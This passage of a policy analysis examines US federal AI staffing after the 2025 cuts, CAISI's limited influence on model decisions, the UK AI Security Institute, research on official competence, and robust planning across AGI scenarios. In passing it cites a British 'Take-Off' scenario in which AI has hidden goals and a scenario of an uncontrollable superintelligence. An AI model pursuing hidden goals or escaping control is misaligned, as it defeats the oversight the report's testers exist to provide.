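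Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) blames the timing of the surge for much of the damage. About a quarter of all federal job notices that asked for AI skills dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired through them were still on probation when the cuts began in February 2025. But the other three-quarters were older, and people hired through those into ordinary permanent posts would mostly have finished a one-year probation. If they left too, the reason must have been something other than weak legal protection.

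An agency can also ease this trade-off by using direct hire authority to fill a permanent post, which gives the employee full protection after a year. The agency gives up flexibility and needs permanent funding for the salary, but the employee is exposed to a change of president for one year instead of the whole appointment.

### The arithmetic of short tours

To stay the same size, a workforce needs yearly hires equal to its size divided by the average stay in years. Maintaining a staff of 1,000 on two-year terms therefore takes 500 hires every year.

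The table shows how this changes with longer stays. It assumes that start dates are spread evenly through the year and that each newcomer needs three months to learn the job. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 would remain after a nine-month hiring freeze (about as long as the one in 2025) if nobody left early.

| Average stay | Hires needed each year | Working time spent learning the job | Staff after a nine-month freeze |
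|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 500 | 12.5% | 625 |
| Three years (half of the fellows extend to four) | 333 | 8% | 750 |
| Four years | 250 | 6% | 813 |
| Eight years | 125 | 3% | 906 |

During a hiring freeze, a programme whose members stay for two years would lose more than a third of its people even if no one were dismissed, compared with less than a tenth for a workforce whose members stay for eight years.

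If one fellow in five left after a year, the average stay would fall to 1.8 years and the programme's hiring would have to rise to 556 people a year. At any moment, about half of the staff would have been in government for less than a year, so fellows would learn much of what they knew about the agency from people nearly as new as themselves.

The Tech Force is still workable. In the second half of 2026, it added people at a rate of about 1,000 a year, twice what it needs to replace those who leave. But a future administration would have to keep recruiting about 500 people a year to maintain its size, and the recruiting drives of 2023 and 2025 both depended on a president's personal interest.

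Brookings suggests that short tours also let permanent officials who dislike a technology project wait for the fellow to leave. That seems right for projects that need years of cooperation from an agency, such as replacing an old benefits system. The problem matters less for a six-month job like building a model to detect fraud.

### The administration's case, and what followed

Officials have defended the smaller workforce by arguing that it saves money and makes room for people with recent private-sector experience, and that the government should do more of its own technical work instead of paying consultants.

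The smaller workforce probably does save money on payroll. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, put the annual cost of full-time federal employees at about $300 billion, according to Federal News Network. If the people who left earned average salaries, an 11% smaller workforce would save roughly $33 billion a year. The rise in total government spending in 2025 doesn't rule out this saving, because salaries are only a small part of that spending.

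Cutting AI specialists contributes almost nothing to that saving, though. Even if each of the 250 surge recruits cost $200,000 a year, removing all of them would save $50 million a year. Based on Kupor's figure of $750 billion a year, the government spends that much on contractors about every 35 minutes.

Kupor's argument about consultants is a good one, but the 2025 cuts were a poor way to act on it. An agency that wants to stop paying a contractor needs employees who can take over the work. At the Pentagon, one official said that Advana had lost 80% of its contract staff and many of its own employees at the same time. *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GAO examined the IT contracts DOGE and DHS cancelled and found that the cancellations did not achieve the intended savings. That finding covers only one department, and GAO plans more reports on the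 cost-cutting of 2025.

The administration has done better at attracting new people. The Tech Force had about 500 engineers at work by November 2026. Kupor has a point when he says, of a job for life, that it would be "unfair for us to promise something we could never deliver", and few software engineers expect one.

Short tours have worked less well among senior officials. Antoine McCord came from the defence company Anduril in March 2025 to be chief information officer of DHS, and was about to leave in August 2026. He was also acting head of information security and ran the department's biometrics office, so his departure would leave three posts to fill. FedScoop's *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* lists technology chiefs at the Transportation, Interior and Health Departments who had stepped down or were about to, along with the federal chief information officer. Agencies that hire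 many leaders at once for about two years should expect to lose them at about the same time.

In February 2025, Frazier anticipated a further argument from some supporters of the cuts, that removing the AI Safety Institute's staff might speed up progress if they were more cautious about AI than the president was. He replied that NIST carries out policies set by others. Later events strengthened his case. In spring 2026, new models proved able to hack into computer networks, and the administration began to favour government oversight of unreleased models, which it had earlier rejected. Staff who had seemed unnecessary under the same president's policy about a year earlier were now useful.

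### The critics' case, and what followed

Critics of the cuts predicted that the government would lose knowledge, frighten off applicants and have to pay to hire the same skills again.

The clearest example of lost knowledge comes from biosecurity, where officials increasingly fear that AI could help people make dangerous pathogens. At the end of the Biden administration, as many as 30 people worked on biosecurity at the White House. The team shrank in 2025, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to former officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. The people filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject. President Trump had ordered a new policy on screening buyers of genetic material by August 2025, but it had still not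 appeared more than a year later.

The missing staff may be only part of the reason. A White House official called the old policy inadequate even though a large team wrote it, and officials may have disagreed about what should replace it. But a junior fellow who couldn't read classified intelligence was probably not much help.

The evidence from NIST is mixed. The team that checks encryption products for federal use cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months in early 2026. Its manager said this progress was "in spite of the loss" of staff and that the queue would be shorter without it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but junior employees used to do part of this work by reading hundreds of pages of documents. Automation can probably replace some of that labour, but not all of it, since someone still has to check the results. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department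 IT official said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

The prediction about applicants has mostly been wrong so far, at least for software engineers. Quirarte thought it would be "really hard" to hire more technologists after the layoffs, yet nearly 10,000 people had applied to the Tech Force by March 2026. By comparison, the DHS AI Corps drew over 14,000 applications for only 50 posts, but the two programmes ran different procedures in different job markets, so this is weak evidence. Applications to the Department of Veterans Affairs fell by half in fiscal 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring*. However, the department mainly recruits health workers, and critics say it had also cut the number of openings.

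These totals could hide the loss of the few people who can test a frontier model, which is the loss that matters most. Nobody has asked them whether the events of 2025 made them less willing to work for the government.

The critics were right about rehiring. Kupor conceded in early 2026 that the government had "some skills that we now need to hire back". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost nearly 40% of its workforce in 2025 and was recruiting again by September 2026. In June 2026 the president directed OPM in a memorandum to speed up the hiring of AI talent by using special pay and hiring powers, according to FedScoop. No public estimate exists of the total cost of the departures and rehiring, including months of full pay for people on deferred resignation and the time newcomers need to be vetted and learn the job.

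### What protects specialists

A permanent post gives good protection against dismissal. Once probation ends, an agency can remove an employee only with a reason or through a formal layoff. Layoffs made up only 1.7% of departures in 2025, nearly all of them at three departments. In November 2025 Congress also cancelled the layoffs that agencies had begun since 1 October and generally banned new ones until 30 January 2026.

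But most people who left in 2025 resigned or retired, and a permanent post does nothing to prevent that. Staff at the Defense Digital Service and engineers at the US DOGE Service resigned because they could no longer do the work they had joined to do, or because they objected to the new work. The protection against dismissal is also getting weaker, because the administration has created job categories from which it can remove people more easily. A specialist who advises on policy seems more likely to be placed in one of these categories than an engineer who maintains a database.

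Congress can also write an office into law. Presidents and agency heads set up the US Digital Service and 18F on their own authority, so their successors could convert the first and close the second on theirs. A statute makes an office harder to abolish but doesn't guarantee it any staff. In March 2025 DHS cut its civil-rights office a week after two senators had warned that the law required the office, according to Bustillo (2025). The White House emptied its pandemic office, which Congress created in 2022, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. The office was presumably easier to revive because it still existed in law, but the White House had to find the experts again.

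Money doesn't keep people in their jobs either. The president proposed cutting NIST's research budget from $857 million to $707 million for fiscal 2026. Congress approved $844 million, a cut of less than 2%, according to NIST (2026), but by then the agency had already lost 17% of its staff. Multi-year funding would help an agency hire during a budget dispute without waiting for Congress, but it protects staff much less against an administration that wants fewer employees. The CHIPS offices had a statute, special hiring powers and billions of dollars still to distribute, yet 42 of the 73 people whom the Commerce Department fired in March 2025 worked there. Their probationary status evidently mattered more than the offices' funding. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) quotes one of those dismissed as saying that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had gone, though that is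 a single employee's figure.

Congress could combine these protections by requiring an office such as CAISI to keep a minimum number of permanent technical staff and to report every quarter on how many it has. An administration could still make the work so unpleasant that people left, but it would have to replace them, and the reports would quickly show if it didn't.

A cheaper improvement for the Tech Force would be to offer good fellows a permanent post after their first year, as the US Digital Corps does after the second. If half of them accepted and stayed for eight years in total, the average stay would rise to five years and the programme would need 200 hires a year instead of 500. Their time as fellows should count towards probation. Otherwise, the best fellows would remain among the easiest employees to dismiss for another year after moving into permanent jobs.

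## Whether specialists in government change decisions and results

A government can hire good specialists, keep them for years and still make the same decisions it would have made without them. Progress reports on AI staffing mostly count people, because agencies have payroll records. They would be more useful if they showed what work those people produced and which decisions changed because of it.

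Suppose a benefits agency is buying software that flags suspicious claims. Its new data scientist tests the software on last year's claims and finds that it would have wrongly flagged claims from thousands of honest people. The agency now has a specialist and a good report, but if the report arrives a month after the agency signed the contract and nobody acts on it, the specialist hasn't changed any decisions.

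Counting the decisions that specialists changed is a stricter measure, but it misses some useful work. If one model in ten has a flaw serious enough to delay its release, accurate testers will change the outcome only about one time in ten. The other nine tests were still worth doing, because officials couldn't have known beforehand which model had the flaw. The tests' value depends on whether officials would have acted on a bad result, which outsiders can seldom tell.

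### Specialists without tools

About half of the employees whom the AI and Tech Talent Task Force surveyed in 2024 lacked what they needed to build or test AI. Over half also had no generative AI tools at work, or didn't know of any, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. If the 172 people hired in the first months of the AI Talent Surge were in the same position, about half of them couldn't have built or tested a model, however skilled they were.

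The survey is too weak to support that estimate, though. Its 161 respondents came from 36 agencies, an average of fewer than five each, and the Task Force didn't say how it chose them or how many had technical jobs. A lawyer who reviews privacy notices doesn't need computing power and has no reason to know how to request it. The shortage among people who build models could be smaller or larger than half.

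The survey shows why a headcount alone can mislead. The agency in GAO's 2021 discussion that lost most of its AI recruits could still have counted each of them as a successful hire. A better survey would cover only technical recruits, six months after they started, and record what they had built or tested so far.

### CAISI and the decisions of 2026

Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy, describes CAISI's team as widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. CAISI kept testing frontier models through all the changes described below.

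In mid-2026, the government made some of its most important decisions so far about particular AI models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Judging such models is CAISI's main job, but Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral part in these decisions.

The decision to block Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle between people with access to the president, according to Transformer. They included chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and the test results appear to have had little influence.

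Transformer also cites a Politico report that named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. None of them worked at CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Later, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

This account calls for some caution. Transformer relied partly on two anonymous sources, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a lot of work on AI safety. Some of the officials may have known CAISI's findings and used them without saying so. Export controls also affect trade and diplomacy, so it is unsurprising that the testers didn't make the decision themselves. Still, one would expect the officials who did to have seen the test results first, and there is little sign that they had.

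Nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, so its tests can change a decision only if someone powerful chooses to ask for them. A larger staff would produce more tests but wouldn't give anyone a reason to ask for them.

CAISI also lost much of its public role. In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing internally. Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

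The halt seems to have been incomplete. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, apparently in July. By August it had also released results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which scored 32% on a test of how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or officials made exceptions.

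Even so, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the office as no longer publishing its research. When only the White House sees the results, it decides how much influence they have, whereas other agencies can use published results when they buy AI and outside researchers can check them.

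The office had no permanent director to argue its case either. Fall, who followed Collin Burns, left in July, and a Commerce official indicated that his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). His acting replacement, Arvind Raman, also runs the rest of NIST.

### Reporting to the White House

In October, the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the office. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

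Two former officials who spoke anonymously to ABC News said the office's officials were instead asked to report informally to a part of the White House. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages.

Critics worry that the White House will politicise the office's findings, or soften them to please AI companies. A tester who finds a serious flaw in a model made by one of the president's allies would have to tell the president's staff, who could keep it quiet. Recent events give this worry some support. The administration had already stopped the office from publishing, and in early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Cairncross's office had declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing scheme. Cairncross's office had agreed in September to settle a lawsuit with a non-profit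 group over those documents.

Supporters of the move think it could bring the office more prominence, and perhaps more money. They have a good point, because the events of mid-2026 suggest that CAISI's main weakness was its distance from the people making decisions. Even excellent reports are of little use to the president if they come out after the decision. If CAISI's staff now hear about decisions before they are made, they could have more effect than they did as an independent team at NIST.

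It is unclear how much access the testers will gain. In October the president created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names four of its leaders, who report to the president and Wiles: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. Kratsios and Cairncross are not among the four, so the testers may have moved closer to the White House without reaching the group that matters most.

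Losing three senior people could also hurt a small testing team. They would presumably spend more time briefing officials and less supervising tests. That may be worthwhile if their briefings change decisions, but the office would need to replace them, and in late September it wasn't hiring.

The office could gain the influence over private decisions that supporters hope for but lose its freedom to publish, as critics fear. A reasonable compromise would let its leaders advise the White House while its technical staff stayed at NIST and published their results after a fixed delay, without details that would help attackers.

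### The bills to put the office into law

Officials in the Biden administration created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican and computer engineer, wants Congress to do so. At a hearing in January 2026, he argued that it was unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios supported him at the hearing, but wanted the office to concentrate on technical standards, which he considered NIST's strength. By July he also wanted it to recruit model testers.

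Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft also included a temporary ban on some state AI laws, which most Democrats opposed. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills.

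The House Science Committee approved the CAISI bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The vote was unanimous, but the bill's funding had fallen to $20 million a year. Transformer explains that a procedural rule stopped members from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million, then withdrew it. The senior Democrat on the committee, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported him.

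*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills the committee had approved had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into a single bill for a vote in December. Even if that bill passes, it would only authorise spending, and Congress may not provide the money, just as it did not for the AI scholarship.

A law would give the office some stability, which should help it recruit. But the bill would mostly write CAISI's existing duties into law, and CAISI had little effect on the decisions about Mythos and Fable. The bill would also require a study of whether the office should leave NIST or gain new powers. Some members have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting business can conflict with finding faults in companies' products.

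A duty to respond would help more directly. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't regulate anyone, but the law requires the secretary of transportation to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting any of them. Congress could similarly require any official who restricts or clears a frontier model to get CAISI's assessment first and explain any disagreement with it. The official could still overrule CAISI, and in an emergency could give the explanation afterwards.

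### The British institute

UK AISI does similar work to CAISI. In July 2026, it had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. It therefore had up to twice as much to spend per employee, which matters because testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power.

By November, ABC News was putting CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget, a larger gap than Transformer had reported. The two outlets probably count different American funding. Transformer includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million. ABC News counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year.

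UK AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column. At October's exchange rate of roughly $1.34 to the pound, that is about $89 million.

| American funding counted | Amount per year | British budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding only | $10 million | 8.9 |
| Regular funding plus half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| House bill, if fully funded | $20 million | 4.4 |
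| June draft, if fully funded | $100 million | 0.9 |

The calculation matches the July figure almost exactly and is close to the November one. The loan covers only two years, so it makes CAISI look better off than it is.

The gap may soon widen, because the British government announced a further £120 million for its institute in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the money covered three years, it would add £40 million a year and take the budget above $140 million.

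AISI and CAISI do much the same work in their public assessments of Chinese models. AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and planned to test Kimi K3, and CAISI assessed both models. AISI used short tasks at four levels of difficulty and simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. This overlap is useful because governments can be more confident in a result that two teams have reached separately.

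The offices differ more in their work with American companies. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. Some of CAISI's findings may have been confidential, so the lists could understate its contribution. Developers can fix vulnerabilities they know about before release, so these findings are the clearest sign that UK AISI's work has practical effects.

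The British institute also has better access to people in power than the American office does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. It still publishes despite these ties, which weakens the argument that the American office must choose between access and independence.

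UK AISI's influence on government decisions is harder to show. It has no regulatory powers, and none of these connections proves that a minister changed a decision because of its tests. techUK's *Budget Bytes* praises the institute as "a genuine source of technical expertise and influence", but techUK is a trade group that had lobbied for the institute's extra funding. The funding suggests ministers value the institute, though they announced the money after a series of alarming incidents and might have given it to any office that worked on AI safety.

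The British institute has also faced an easier test of its influence. The most powerful models mostly come from American companies, and the US government can stop those companies from releasing them, so businesses and officials in Washington have strong reasons to fight over each decision. British ministers rarely face a comparable decision, so their advisers have fewer powerful opponents.

### What research says about competent officials

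Nobody seems to have measured how much AI specialists improve government decisions. Economists have studied other officials in more detail, mostly in purchasing, where overspending and delays are easier to see.

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2020), Francesco Decarolis and colleagues compared the competence of US federal bureaus with the outcomes of their service and construction contracts. They measured competence from employees' answers to a government-wide survey. Difficult projects might both run late and drive good staff away, so a simple comparison could mislead. The economists therefore looked at what happened after certain employees died, since a death reduces a bureau's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts.

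More competent bureaus had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiated contracts. If every bureau had been as competent as NASA, which was in the top tenth, the economists estimated that the contracts they studied would have had 4.8 million fewer days of delay and $6.7 billion less in overruns. Cooperation within an office seemed to explain much of the effect, which suggests that placing one brilliant engineer in an agency that doesn't want them is less likely to work.

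Some of the delays may have come from the grief and unfinished work that follow a colleague's death, rather than from the lost skill. The result is also hard to apply to AI, because a contractor can deliver an AI system on time and on budget that gives wrong answers, which an agency will usually find harder to notice than an unfinished bridge.

Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi studied a much larger set of purchases, 16 million by public bodies in Russia, in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023). They compared prices for narrowly defined items, such as the same kind of printer paper. Many officials bought for several organisations, and many organisations used several officials, so the researchers could separate the effect of the official from that of the organisation. If prices fall wherever a particular official does the buying, the official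 is probably the reason, and if a hospital overpays no matter who does the buying, the reason is probably the hospital.

The officials and organisations in charge of purchasing accounted for 39% of the variation in prices. Buyers who paid less also did better on measures of quality, so they weren't just buying worse goods. A policy of favouring domestic suppliers substantially improved results, but only where the officials applying it were ineffective.

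The study is strong evidence that who does the buying matters, but weaker evidence for hiring more specialists. It measured how well officials performed, not what they knew, and in Russia an official who pays low prices may simply be more honest. The study also relied on many purchases of nearly identical goods. Agencies buy far fewer AI systems, and two contracts for a chatbot may have little in common.

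The most relevant study for the argument about contractors is *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023). Zachary Liscow, William Nober and Cailin Slattery surveyed US highway officials and road builders across the 50 states and compared their answers with project costs. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's reliance on consultants (roughly the difference between an average state and one at the 84th percentile) was associated with costs nearly 20% higher, or about $70,000 per mile of lane. Each additional bidder on a project was associated with costs about 8% lower.

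These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A state with difficult roads or complicated rules may need more consultants and also pay more for other reasons. Road agencies have also been resurfacing roads for decades, so keeping that skill on staff is fairly simple. But an agency has to keep updating its in-house AI skills, which makes contractors more attractive for AI than for roads.

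Savings much smaller than 20% can justify hiring specialists. An agency that spends $100 million a year on AI contracts could employ 25 specialists at $200,000 each and recover the cost if they cut that spending by 5%. An agency that spends only $5 million would have to save all of it to cover the same 25 salaries, so it would do better to borrow a specialist from another agency for a few weeks.

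None of these studies shows whether technical advice changes the mind of someone in power, but an experiment in Brazil came closer. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), they found that this raised the chance that a town sent such letters by about 10 percentage points.

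That is a large effect for a short information session, and it shows that some politicians act on evidence when they hear it. But reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and no powerful company opposes them. A CAISI tester who recommends delaying a model worth billions of dollars would be asking for something much harder. The result suggests that testers with access to decision-makers can influence uncontested decisions, which probably make up most of an agency's decisions about AI.

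### Audits of the digital teams

In August 2016, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 18F had helped 18 agencies with 32 projects and that the US Digital Service had helped 11 agencies with 13. The agencies were generally satisfied with the work. But neither team had fully measured its own results, so GAO couldn't say how much the projects had improved public services.

Satisfaction is weak evidence of better results. An agency that asked for help has a reason to say the help was worthwhile, and managers may like a team that builds what they wanted, even if the public never uses it. GAO also found problems in how the teams coordinated with agencies' chief information officers, who usually have to run the new system after the teams leave.

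The inspector general of the General Services Administration was more critical. 18F was supposed to cover its costs by charging the agencies it helped, but an October 2016 audit found that it had lost about $31.7 million since its launch in 2014. Its staff spent more than half their time on work they couldn't bill.

The losses show poor financial planning but are weak evidence of whether 18F was good value. If its engineers talked an agency out of a bad $50 million contract, the agency kept the savings and 18F recorded only a few weeks of fees. Those savings would not appear in an audit of 18F's own accounts. To find them, auditors would have had to ask each agency what it planned to buy before 18F arrived.

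A second audit, in February 2017, found that 18F had ignored its parent agency's security rules. Of the 116 pieces of software its staff used, 100 lacked the required approval. The inspector general was right to object, because unapproved software can expose government data. But 18F's engineers had modern software partly because they didn't wait for permission, while other federal employees complained about a shortage of tools.

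In California, 18F's advice clearly changed a decision. In 2015 the state was about to seek a single contractor to replace the computer system that social workers use to track children at risk of abuse. 18F and other outside advisers persuaded it to divide the project into smaller contracts, so that social workers could try each part before the state paid for the next. The advice was sensible, and software engineers commonly recommend this approach.

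The new system was still unfinished in 2024. The state had changed its plans again, and costs had risen well above the early estimates. 18F was not in charge for most of that time, and a single large contract might have turned out worse.

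## Whether the capacity helps in every AGI future

Most of the evidence on government specialists comes from ordinary work such as roads, websites and software contracts. Some advocates claim more broadly that specialists would be worth having however AGI develops. To test that claim, we need a way to compare choices without knowing which future will arrive.

### Regret and robustness

Regret in a particular future is the value of the best choice minus the value of the choice the government made. If the best choice would have been worth 8 and the government's choice was worth 5, the regret is 3.

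A no-regret option only has to do at least as well as doing nothing, so choosing it can still lead to large regret. Suppose a training course is worth 1 in every future, which is always better than doing nothing. In a future where permanent staff would have been worth 8, a government that chose the course has a regret of 7.

An option is robust if its largest regret across all the futures considered is small. A robust option may still be slightly worse than doing nothing in some of them. A no-regret option is never worse than doing nothing, so doing nothing is no-regret by definition, but it may not be robust.

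Analysts developed robust methods for deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) defines as situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. RAND has used these methods to plan water supplies and protect coasts. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes using computers to test a strategy against a very large number of possible futures, to make better decisions rather than better predictions. The approach suits AGI because experts' forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades.

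### What the AGI scenarios say about government expertise

Several groups have published sets of AGI futures that could be used for such a test. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight, based on earlier research and 26 interviews. In four of them, several actors race to develop AGI, and in the other four, a single actor leads. Each set of four includes one future in which AGI strengthens the United States, one in which it strengthens US adversaries, one in which it weakens both, and one in which something halts AGI development.

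Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their impact, not their likelihood, and make no specific policy recommendations based on them. They conclude that investing in US leadership in AI research and talent recruitment would be a foundation for several of the favourable futures. But they mean talent across the whole country, not just in the government, and this investment may not help in the unfavourable futures.

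Technical officials would have a lot of work in some of these futures. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, but the United States and China both evade it and neither can reliably check what the other is doing. In "The New '90s", the US government controls AI development directly. Pavel and colleagues don't compare how either future would turn out with and without specialists in government.

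They came closest in their interviews. In one question, they asked what would probably happen if private companies led AI development and the US government largely struggled to understand or influence it. In another, they asked about a government takeover of AI development. The published summary doesn't give separate answers to either question. Even if it did, the answers would be indirect evidence, since a government can understand AI well and still fail to influence it.

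The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, ranging from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and has hidden goals. The office left out any action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. A department could add a technical team to each future, but it would have to work out for itself what would change.

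*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports on a workshop that the Canadian government co-hosted in March 2025. The workshop's scenarios range from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control, and the report recommends using such scenarios to test whether policies are robust. One of its proposals is that nobody should develop AGI until a legitimate and qualified process has found the risk tolerable. That process would clearly need technical experts, because scientists would estimate the risk, while politicians and citizens would decide how much to accept. But those scientists could work at universities as easily as in government.

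The scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, include one in which progress plateaus and AI remains useful but narrow. A fair test of whether the capacity helps in every future needs a scenario like this, because otherwise the test would assume that AGI is coming.

Nobody seems to have published the most obvious test, running the same crisis exercise with and without government specialists. Organisers could give some teams a technical official, others a contractor and the rest no expert, then show every team the same misleading claim from an AI company. Judges who didn't know which expert each team had, if any, would rate the decisions. This would show whether specialists help people who are willing to listen. It would be less informative about real politics, because volunteers have little reason to ignore unwelcome advice.

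### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. They are the net values of three choices in four futures.

| Choice (invented values) | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Experts ignored | AI does most technical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing staff | 8 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Contractors | 5 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Standing staff are most valuable if AI progress is slow, because they have years to learn an agency's work. They are less valuable if progress is rapid, because some arrive too late to help. If officials ignore them, the government pays their salaries without benefiting from their work. If AI does most technical work, contractors are a slightly better choice than standing staff because the government can cancel a contract more easily than it can cut staff.

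To find the regrets, subtract each value from the highest value in its column.

| Choice (invented regrets) | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Experts ignored | AI does most technical work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing staff | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contractors | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Nothing | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Standing staff are the most robust choice, with a largest regret of 2. They are not a no-regret option, because the government would be better off with neither staff nor contractors if officials ignored the experts. Contractors are not a no-regret option either.

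The government could also split its money between staff and contractors. If half the money buys half the value, an even split is worth 6.5, 2, −1.5 and 2.5 in the four futures. The largest regret for an even split is 1.5, which is lower than for either choice alone, and with these numbers no other split has a lower one. In practice a split might do better than this, because a small staff can check the contractors' work.

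Staff's lead over contractors could easily be reversed. Suppose the harm from having experts and ignoring them were 4 instead of 2, perhaps because officials use the experts' presence to make a bad decision look well informed. The largest regret for staff would then rise to 4, and contractors would become the more robust choice.

Comparing the largest regrets also leaves out how likely each future is. Let *p* be the chance that officials ignore the experts, and suppose the other three futures are equally likely. The expected value of staff is then 4.33(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, and that of contractors is 3(1 − *p*) − *p*. With these values, staff are the best choice if *p* is below about 57%, contractors are best between 57% and 75%, and doing nothing is best above 75%.

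In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine robust satisficing, a rule that recommends an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. They ask whether the rule is plausible only because people are relying on probabilities they claim not to have.

The example shows why this worry is reasonable. If "well enough" means a value of at least 2, staff do well enough in three futures and contractors in two. If it means at least 1, or at least 3, they tie. Counting futures also gives each one the same weight, so an analyst could change the result by splitting rapid progress into two futures. That split wouldn't change the largest regret if both halves had the same values, but adding one extreme future could change it a lot.

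### Whether the staff would arrive in time

One objection is that AGI will arrive before the government has hired anyone who can help. The strength of this objection depends on when AGI is forecast to arrive, and forecasters are often predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good at software engineering that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

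*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) explains a simple version of a newer method. It estimates how much AI speeds up programmers today and assumes that the extra speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that programmers with AI are now twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speedup. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

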